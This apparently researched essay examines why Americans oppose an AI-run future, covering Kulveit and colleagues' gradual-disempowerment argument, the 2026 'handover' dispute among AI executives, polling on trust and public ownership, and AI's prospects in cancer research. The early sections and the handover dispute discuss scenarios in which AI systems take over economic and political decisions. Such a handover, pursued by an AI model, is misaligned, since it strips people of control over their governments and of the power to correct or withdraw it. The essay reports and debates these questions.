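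Kulveit and colleagues' nearest real example is the rentier state, a government that lives on something like oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can ignore most of the population and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The evidence for this is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are only a partial test of what would happen if governments needed almost nobody.

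Sharing the wealth would not solve the problem. If AI took most jobs and the government paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on the state, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the payments fix the economic problem by making people rely more on politics just as politics becomes less reliable. This gives people a reason besides pride or routine to prefer a job to a payment.

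People in general could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps people in charge of its investments may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist handing decisions to AI to give way eventually to those who don't.

Disempowerment could be absolute or relative. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford basic goods, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today. The economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the law is. This looks much like the abundance that boosters promise, so someone who rejects a successful AI future may be rejecting the loss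 of power that comes with it.

Retired people offer a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments protect their pensions, mainly because they vote and because younger workers expect to grow old. This suggests votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. But a vote counts only if officials and soldiers honour the result, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will replace them too.

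Losing relative power is not always bad. Aristocrats lost much of theirs during the Industrial Revolution, but many stayed comfortable, and few people now regret the change. But that power passed to a larger number of people. With AI, it might pass to the machines or, perhaps more plausibly, to the few people who own them, and most people would lose their leverage either way.

The argument is a prediction from theory, and neither the theory nor the polls show that ordinary people reason this way. Teslo thinks most people sense the danger instinctively without having a name for it. The Blue Rose results she reports are consistent with that, but they would look the same if people just thought AI would make poor decisions.

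### Governing worse, but governing

Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still under American rule, said he preferred a government "run like hell by Filipinos" to one "run like heaven by Americans". He would accept worse results in return for self-rule. Independence movements don't clearly show whether other people share this preference, because colonial rulers seldom governed well and their subjects had good reasons to fear both their mistakes and their power.

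In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a perfectly good and wise despot, a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Mill thought this would be bad even if the despot never made a mistake, because people who never decide anything lose the ability to think and act for themselves. His despot closely resembles a benevolent superintelligence. People may also value making decisions whether or not it improves them. Their reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any experience they wanted, suggests they value doing things for themselves.

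Others base humanity's right to rule on something besides competence or personal growth. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, whom Mills describes as a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On that view, how well an AI could govern doesn't affect whether it should.

Economists have found that people will pay to keep a decision. In an experiment published in 2014, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz asked participants how well another person would have to perform before they would hand over a choice that affected their own earnings. They used each answer to identify two gambles that the participant treated as equally good, one with control and one without. Later, participants put a price on the same gambles with no decision attached. If control had no value in itself, the prices should have matched.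 Most people put a higher price on the gamble that had come without control, so they had been giving up money to keep the decision. The stakes were small and the alternative was another person, not a machine, but unlike the polls, the experiment separates the value of deciding from the fear of bad results.

How much people value human government seems to depend on the country, and perhaps on its politicians. In 2021, before ChatGPT, IE University in Spain surveyed people about replacing some of their national legislators with an algorithm. The idea was supported by 51% of respondents in Europe, 66% in Spain and three-quarters in China, but opposed by 69% in Britain and 60% in America. Giving an algorithm some seats is far from letting AI rule, and opinion may have changed since, but the results suggest that American attitudes aren't universal.

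Ordinary voters would have something to lose if AI took over decisions, because together they can remove a government. This is true even though one vote almost never decides an election and most Americans already think the system favours the elite. The fear of losing leverage and the value of self-government both raise the question of whether voters could also remove an AI.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

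The idea of a "handover" to AI reached the wider public in the autumn of 2026. That October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, attacked the idea in a Harvard lecture. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes the lecture, in which he said, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He said the industry largely agreed that AI would inevitably surpass people and take increasing control of companies and governments, but did not agree that this would be good.

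OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November, noting that it gave the author's own views (Ball, 2026, *The Silent Consensus*). Ball's team exists to work on a practical version of the problem, which is how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*).

Ball's main evidence is the job market. He argued that someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is a fair point against confident predictions, but a healthy job market now fits both views. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong. If companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people,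 he said, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go "out the window". Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of competition.

In Axios on 25 November, Mills cited unnamed sources in reporting that people at Anthropic commonly think humans should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humans will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She also listed public remarks by Amodei, including his 2024 suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. A slide several years old, which emerged in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

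Some rival executives had already opposed handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Elon Musk, by contrast, expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", although he has backed technology to link brains to computers so that people can keep up.

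Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will" and said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He does not want AI to govern, but he thinks more automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is often desirable and will save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit the damage to jobs or to keep AI from building its successors without enough human supervision. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei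 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

Amodei's denial and Axios's report can both be true. The headline was about surrendering free will, but the sources described ceding some decisions, which Amodei accepts for certain tasks. He has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if AI would make better decisions. Because its sources are unnamed, the report gives little indication of how many Anthropic employees want to cede more than he does. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its story.

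Some critics do not accept Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That community only partly overlaps with Anthropic's staff, so the estimate is weak evidence about the company.

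On 30 November, OpenAI went further than Amodei had. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported. The promise would be hard to keep because the limits depend on rivals agreeing to them and Altman has described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

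Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that any AI company has a plan that matches its words. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that most AI leaders know that handing control to AI is unpopular and a poor solution, but have nothing better. He considers every alternative he has seen worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, the executives want the same thing and disagree mainly about how openly to discuss where their products lead. The public's wish for human control would then conflict with building superintelligence itself, not just with one company's philosophy.

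### Who gets to choose?

A handover would affect everyone, but only a few companies could bring it about. Teslo thinks it is unfair to force such a large change on everyone else without giving them a say. She points out that Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, a risk the public did not choose. She also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with him and others developing AI, and added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

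In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely criticizes Amodei's appeal to democracy, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Lovely objects that such exercises let people say how they would adjust the machine but not whether it should exist, and that the company decides what to do with the answers. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres likewise accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

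Amodei has partly accepted outside control. Lovely quotes a September 2026 interview in which CBS asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei said he would, to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then softened "handing over" to some form of oversight or joint governance, which he said would take years. Lovely objects to that timeline because Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

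Defenders of the companies can reply that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet. Inventors offered them, people bought them, and governments regulated them afterwards. A vote at the start might have blocked things that people later valued. A Harris poll in 1969 found that most Americans thought in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. By 1978, when the first baby conceived this way was born, more than half said they would use the technique if they could not otherwise have children.

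Voters have sometimes decided on a technology, though, with different outcomes. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, which never opened. In 1998 about two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering after scientists warned that the limits would damage medical research. The Swiss vote suggests that a public can accept a controversial technology for the sake of medicine when it has a real choice and a specific proposal. It also shows that asking for consent doesn't require waiting for everyone to agree.

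Buying a product is a weak form of consent when other people's purchases change the world around you. Cars reshaped towns even for people who never owned one. AI would likewise affect anyone whose employer, bank or government adopted it, and Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults already say their job requires them to use it. Defenders could fairly answer that AI differs from earlier products only in degree, and that elected governments can still intervene.

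A permanent handover to AI would also take away people's power to withdraw consent. Voters who regret a nuclear power station can pay to close it, but voters who regret giving AI the final say might have no way to take it back. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that nobody can use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. A referendum on a handover would raise the same problem on a larger scale, because even if 60% of Americans voted for it, they would also bind the other 40%, people abroad who had no vote, and everyone born later.

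## Do people refuse the promise or disbelieve it?

Someone who wants humans to keep governing would turn down an AI future even if it went well. But many people who give pollsters the same answers may want the cheap goods, free time and cured diseases. They may just distrust AI's boosters and not expect these benefits to reach them.

### Why people might not believe it

Amodei gave his version of this explanation in a long post on X on 15 August 2026. As Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he rejected the idea that his own warnings had turned the public against AI. He agreed that the public views AI negatively, but blamed a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades. Ordinary people, he wrote, suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He therefore saw little use in a cheerful marketing campaign.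 In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Amodei calls the line about curing cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and writes that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He agreed that it was fair to criticize AI companies, including his own, for not yet keeping their big promises.

Amodei's diagnosis is candid, but it also suits him. If the distrust is old and general, no AI company caused it, and the remedy is for AI companies to carry on with their plans. He also conceded in the post that AI tends to concentrate power, because models improve as companies put more resources into them. People who fear ending up powerless would therefore still have reason to, even if AI cured cancer.

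The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, puts more of the blame on the companies. He argues that executives advertised devastation, as when Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks they did this to make money, by impressing investors and scaring businesses into adopting AI before their rivals did. He also argues that companies forced AI on people. Employers press their staff to use it, partly because financial markets reward fast adoption, and Google built it into its search engine without a way to opt out. The other causes he names are data centers, the tech industry's declining reputation and resentment of the very rich people who control AI.

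Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks people doubt they will share in the promised benefits. Quoted in IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026), he says disruption has winners and losers, and many Americans, judging by the past 20 years of technology, are "not convinced they're going to be the winners". IntelligentHQ also reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear AI will replace jobs their families depend on.

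That fear extends beyond people on low incomes. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that 56% of adults were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year. Postgraduates worry about job loss more than people with less education do. Persily could still be right if professionals now expect to lose out too.

Amodei, Persily and Krugman describe different doubts. The people Amodei describes think the promise is a trick, while those Persily describes may fully believe that AI will make somebody rich. Part of Krugman's argument also fits the agency explanation, because workers whose employer makes them use AI have lost a choice, whether or not they trust the company that built it.

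### What each explanation predicts

If people oppose an AI future because they don't believe in its benefits, support should rise once they receive some of those benefits or have a firm claim to them. If they oppose it because they would lose the power to decide, benefits alone should make little difference.

| Change | Prediction if people disbelieve the promise | Prediction if people fear losing agency |
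|---|---|---|
| AI delivers a cure for a major disease | Trust in the companies rises, and so does support for the future they describe | People welcome the cure and still oppose a world run by AI |
| Citizens receive a share of AI profits | Support rises, especially among people who expected to lose out | Support barely changes |
| Citizens also get votes in AI companies | Support rises about as much as it does for money alone | Support rises if the votes carry real power |
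| People become convinced that AI will be as capable as its makers expect | Support rises, because the benefits look real | Opposition may grow, because the loss of control looks real |

The third row complicates the test because "shared ownership" can mean a payment or a say in how a company behaves, and only the first meaning clearly distinguishes refusal from disbelief.

### How far people trust AI companies

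In Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The figure was 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

People are just as suspicious when the companies ask for rules. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, and 43% thought the main purpose was to benefit the companies. Amodei may be right, as he argued in his post, that honesty about risks doesn't damage a company's credibility, but these figures suggest it doesn't add much credibility either.

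Blue Rose Research measured trust in the promises more directly by asking 2,716 people how much they trusted two statements from government and technology industry leaders. When leaders say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone, 36% trust them and 56% don't. When leaders say AI will not cause widespread job losses, 26% trust them and 67% don't. These results are the best evidence for the disbelief explanation, although the question grouped politicians with executives, so people may have been thinking of only one group.

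Disbelief can't account for all of the opposition, though. If 36% believe that AI will benefit everyone and only 20% welcome a world without work, at least 16% believe in the benefits but don't welcome that world. The estimate is rough because the polls questioned different people eight months apart, and because an economy that benefits everyone could still have plenty of jobs.

The history of distrust also fits Amodei's account only in part. Krugman cites Pew surveys in which 71% of Americans said in 2015 that tech companies had a positive effect on the country, and he says this goodwill was gone by 2022. But concern about AI did not jump until 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Distrust of tech companies may have made people quick to think badly of AI, but something about AI itself seems to have set off the jump in concern.

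Pew's figures also count against Krugman's first point, since concern nationwide hardly changed after Amodei's 2025 warning about jobs. But it rose sharply among adults under 30, who are the most likely to be looking for the entry-level jobs he said would disappear.

### A rigged economy

Blue Rose Research's work from December 2025 to March 2026 describes AI as arriving in an economy that Americans already consider rigged. In December, 61% said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and only 25% felt confident about their financial future. Overall, 64% thought things were rigged for the elite, including 88% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 67% of swing voters and 41% of Trump voters.

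Belief that the system is rigged is probably not the main cause of opposition to AI. If it were, Harris voters should dislike AI far more than Trump voters do. But Democrats and Republicans differ by only 5 points on fear of job losses and not at all on hope for medical research. They differ by 22 points on whether AI is developing too fast, which is still less than half the 47-point gap on whether the system is rigged. The belief may still explain some of the hostility on the left, and Trump voters could distrust AI companies for other reasons, such as thinking they are too liberal.

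Blue Rose found that 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about losing one because of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to have made people more worried, which suggests that some answers express general unease about the technology rather than a judgment about their own prospects.

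Amodei's explanation would predict that unease, but it does not explain why people who trust nobody much still have a clear preference about who should be in charge. When Verasight asked who should have final authority in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the US government and 15% chose AI companies. That gap is 34 points, while in Anthropic's survey the federal government led the companies on trust by only 5 points. People may prefer a government they hardly trust because they can vote it out, which fits the agency explanation.

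Many people may also just want the decision to go to someone who doesn't profit from it. Verasight's respondents were about twice as likely to trust the government as Anthropic to judge a model's safety (30% to 14%), though the two were in a public dispute over one of Anthropic's models at the time. The most trusted group in Anthropic's survey was independent experts, who are not elected.

### Who should own AI?

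Most Americans support taking a large part of the AI industry into public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Verasight described the proposal to a random half of its sample without naming him, and 69% supported it, including 59% of Republicans. Among those told it was his, 64% supported it, including 48% of Republicans. The 5-point difference in total support could be due to chance, because it is within the margin of error for comparing the two groups. Support was highest among people aged 18 to 29, at 81%.

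The law would share control of AI companies as well as money. According to Fortune (2026), it would give the government voting shares and board seats, and spend the revenue on cash payments and public goods. *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Sanders's argument that ordinary people would gain "a direct role" in deciding what becomes of AI. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a milder version called a Public Wealth Fund. Companies would donate the shares, and the fund could pay its returns directly to citizens.

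OpenAI's fund would test the disbelief explanation because it offers people a share of the gains but no control. Sanders's fund offers both, so either explanation could account for its popularity. Verasight's summary of its question mentions a fund that the American public would own, but no board seats or votes, so most respondents were probably thinking about money.

Critics dispute how much the 69% means. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists objections including property rights, the risk of discouraging investment, and the wording of the survey. The wording matters because, as far as Verasight describes the question, respondents heard about a transfer of stock to the public but nothing about its costs. They may also have imagined a large payment. OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion in June 2026, so each US resident's share of half the company would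 be worth roughly $1,250, and the yearly income from it would be far smaller. Even the income from half of every AI company would not replace a wage unless the companies became much more valuable, as boosters expect.

Support for sharing the wealth also doesn't show that sharing would make people like AI. Someone who hates the industry might back the fund to punish or restrain it. The same problem affects other results from Blue Rose Research. In its polling, 55% thought tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% thought they should profit as much as the market allows. Asked how to fund a programme to protect workers, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred a tax on fortunes of more than $50 million. Trump voters (50%) and Harris voters (47%) were about equally likely to choose the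 tax on AI companies.

Ramamurti reports the results that come closest to separating the two explanations, because Blue Rose asked the same 12,000 people about ownership and about life without work. Asked who should own robots and AI systems, people most often said that every citizen should own an equal share, and even more wanted the companies' profits shared with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more in favor of private ownership, but more of them still preferred sharing. Yet most of these people did not welcome a life without work.

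People can therefore want a fair share of AI's gains without wanting the future that produces them. This counts against the simplest form of the disbelief explanation but doesn't refute it, because someone who thinks every citizen *should* own a share may be sure this will never happen, and may have rejected the world without work for that reason. Blue Rose did not publish a result showing how people would answer if they already owned their share.

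### Believing in AI without wanting it

People might also doubt that the technology will be good enough to keep the promise. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the public's expectations with those of people inside the industry, using mostly the same questions for US adults and Anthropic employees. According to a Korean-language summary by Park Jung-hwan (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel in August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees from every department answered an internal poll.

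The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but they expected very different things by 2030:

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their working hours that AI could cover | 28% (workers) | 75% |
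| Growth in US economic output that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The last row comes from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, so it depends on the model as well as the answers. Even the public's 5.4% would be about twice the growth rate Americans are used to.

The public's 39% is also a little too high because Sacher and colleagues left out adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the sample on each question. As a share of all adults surveyed, the figure is between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip questions. The public's share reached 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, so expectations may be rising.

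Most Americans don't think AI will become as capable as its developers expect. Staff have better information because they work with the most advanced models every day, but their money and careers also depend on the company's success. A person who doubts that AI can make a great discovery by 2030 has good reason to doubt that it will soon cure cancer.

But persuading the doubters might not make them like AI more. Sacher and colleagues found that people who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar for US workers and Anthropic's employees. They conclude that the two groups disagree about what AI will be able to do but largely agree on how its abilities would affect jobs. If ordinary workers came to share Anthropic employees' view of AI, they would probably expect many more people to lose their jobs. The link is a correlation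 across people, though, so changing one person's mind about AI may not change their view of unemployment in the same way.

Anthropic's larger survey offers further evidence that belief and acceptance are partly separate. Respondents rated how well AI could do 14 work tasks and how much they wanted it involved in those tasks in their own jobs. On research, 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans. Across the tasks, people accepted AI more readily where they rated it higher, as the disbelief explanation predicts. Yet even on the tasks where they rated it highest, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. They may have been protecting their pay or a part of the job they enjoy.

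### Would a real cure win people over?

Amodei's prediction that a cure would restore trust is hard to check until one exists, but AI companies can point to smaller successes. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the benefits of AI "are already starting to arrive". Her examples include new protein binders that Claude designed. These small proteins attach to a target and are an early step towards a drug. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid group used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. These results are useful, but none is a cure, and most Americans have probably never heard of them.

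The drug industry is a better guide, because it has already delivered what AI companies are promising. In 2019, 27% of Americans told Gallup that they had a positive view of it. Over the next two years, drug companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in record time and saved millions of lives. By 2023, the positive share had fallen to 18%. An industry can therefore save millions of lives and still be unpopular, and people will take a company's medicine without trusting the company. The decline doesn't show that cures reduce trust, because arguments over drug prices, opioids and the vaccines themselves all contributed to it.

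Price would matter for an AI cure as well. If AI found a treatment for Alzheimer's that most families could not afford, people who had thought the promise was a lie would have to admit they were wrong, while those who had expected the benefits to go to someone else would feel they had been right.

The views of the heaviest AI users suggest what more trust might change. About 6% of Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day at both work and home. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of everyone, and they wanted it to act in nearly the same areas. These users are disproportionately young, male and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds call themselves early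 adopters, so their trust may have come before their heavy use. If a cure made the rest of the public more like them, AI companies could expect fewer calls to slow or stop AI development and about as many calls for government oversight.

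## Does curing disease require accepting the rest?

People can believe everything boosters say about medicine and still reject the future they describe, if they think the cures could arrive without it. On this view, ending cancer doesn't require giving up human work and human control, so opposing the rest of that future causes no deaths. The Future of Life Institute's survey is consistent with this belief. Most respondents saw cures as a good reason to build AI, and most also wanted it delayed or never built. But the survey had no question about whether people think the cures depend on superintelligence.

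Campaigners and commentators make the argument openly. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Thayer (2026) urges a shift from AI that improves itself to AI that cures cancer. A doctor has given the most detailed version of the argument.

### What slows cancer research

Emilia Javorsky has run clinical trials and now directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. The five-year survival rate was 20% when she looked it up as a medical student, and it is now 21.9%. *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what keeps survival rates this low. By some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals stayed flat. Javorsky thinks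 the world already has more brilliant scientists than it can supply with laboratories.

According to Javorsky, the scarce resource is good information about the body. Chess and physics have known rules, so a computer can work out a great deal without observing the world. Biology has no such set of rules, and even the cells of a single tumour can go wrong in different ways, so researchers have to measure. But hospitals designed their electronic records to maximise billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other researchers repeat the work. Javorsky warns that an AI trained on this literature will learn its errors too.

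Drugs must then be tested in people, and about 97% of treatments that cure mice fail at this stage. Trials also take longer when a disease progresses slowly. AI boosters point to the COVID vaccine, which took nine months, but Javorsky replies that COVID lasts about two weeks, while chronic diseases progress over decades. Some drugs fail because they aren't profitable. In 2020, researchers reported that AI had found halicin, an antibiotic. Patients still can't get it, because doctors use new antibiotics sparingly and companies earn little from them.

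The obstacles Javorsky describes are real, but she understates recent progress. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. The American Cancer Society estimates that the US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, thanks to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Even if drug approvals had stayed flat, that would not prove that more intelligence is useless, because researchers may have found the easiest drugs first and needed far more knowledge for later ones.

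People who work with the data support her main point. In a report on a billion-dollar US government plan for AI supercomputers, Fortune (2025) identified data rather than computing power as the bottleneck. Martin Borch Jensen, a biotech founder quoted in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, expects AI to get stuck on questions that need data researchers cannot produce at scale. For example, researchers still need living animals to see how several organs interact in a sick body.

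Javorsky also objects to where the money goes. The National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the US, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, or 1.3% of the $540 billion she says private markets will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the $540 billion pays for data centers that also run ordinary chatbots, and the $7.2 billion excludes drug companies' own research. Biotech's share of investment has fallen to a 20-year low, but investors might not have put their money into biotech even if AI had been less attractive.

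### What specialised tools have achieved

Javorsky wants more money for AI tools that each do one job. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the race to build superintelligence, she said researchers build these tools by choosing something they can measure, collecting enough examples to capture how much it varies, and training a model to find patterns that people miss. This works for mammograms because hospitals hold many scans with a confirmed diagnosis, and for predicting whether a new compound is toxic because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects in people.

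There is strong trial evidence for screening. Demsas cites a Swedish trial in which AI-supported screening led to 12% fewer interval cancers, which are tumours that appear between scheduled scans. Early detection matters because nearly all patients whose breast cancer has not spread survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread to other organs. Part of that gap exists only because survival is counted from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even if the patient dies on the same day. A fall in interval cancers is more convincing because it isn't affected by this.

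AI has further to go in drug discovery. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80–90% of drugs found with AI's help passed Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, no better than usual. The Phase 2 figure rests on only about ten drugs, but the pattern fits Javorsky's account, because AI has good data on toxicity and poor data on disease.

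Rentosertib is the first drug from generative AI to reach Phase 3, the large trials that come before approval. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to target and to design the molecule. It dosed the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. In an earlier trial of 71 people, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate drug, but by the start of Phase 3 it had been testing the drug in people for more than four years.

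Some claims about AI cures go well beyond this record. When Moderna's cancer vaccine made headlines, many people in Silicon Valley presented it as an AI discovery. Machine learning did help develop it, as it does in most large biomedical projects, but Transformer pointed out that the first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

### Could a more general AI remove the obstacles?

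Boosters can accept every obstacle Javorsky lists and still disagree with her, because several of them are research problems. She calls finding reliable biomarkers the most valuable technical problem in medicine, because these early signs in the body that a treatment is working could shorten ten-year trials to a few years. Her plan also needs better laboratory models of human tissue, cleaner data and redesigned trials. Unlike a tool that reads mammograms, an AI that outperformed the best scientists could work on all of these at once.

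General AI could also bring much larger gains than specialised tools have so far. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* argues that anyone who thinks people might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure soon after AI can do the research itself. If that is right, slowing down AI could delay medical progress by decades. A reader of the post replied that curing cancer does not need such general AI.

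Better drugs might also make trials shorter. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. The statistics partly support him. A trial that tests whether a drug prevents deaths must continue until enough patients have died. For a trial with equal groups, the usual 5% threshold for a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the standard formula is

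deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate without it. A drug that cuts the death rate by a quarter (*h* = 0.75) needs about 380 deaths. One that halves it needs only about 65, so the trial can be much smaller or finish much sooner.

Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei's view is common but flawed, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The formula also helps less with prevention. Trials of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds would take years, however well the drug worked, unless researchers found a biomarker that regulators trusted.

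Boosters can add that sceptics have underestimated AI before. In 2021, forecasters predicted that the best AI would score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50%. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, expects AI to transform much else but thinks cancer is different. Demsas reports her view that language models do well on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that curing cancer involves many tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

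Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay in *F Cancer* but thinks she underrates how much better the algorithms need to become. He quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says today's models have learned human language but not the language of chemistry, physics and biology. If Marcus is right, some cures will need far better AI than today's. But an AI that understands chemistry would not also have to run companies or governments.

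Even if curing disease requires very powerful AI, governments could allow it in laboratories and restrict it elsewhere. Funding it would be harder. Investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars partly because they expect AI to do a large share of all paid work, and they might spend far less on a system that only did medical research.

People can have much of what AI already does in medicine, including screening and toxicity tests, without accepting the rest. Nobody yet knows whether this is also true of cures for the hardest diseases, because no AI has shown how far a superhuman scientist could overcome slow experiments and poor data.

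### Doctors on the ten-year promise

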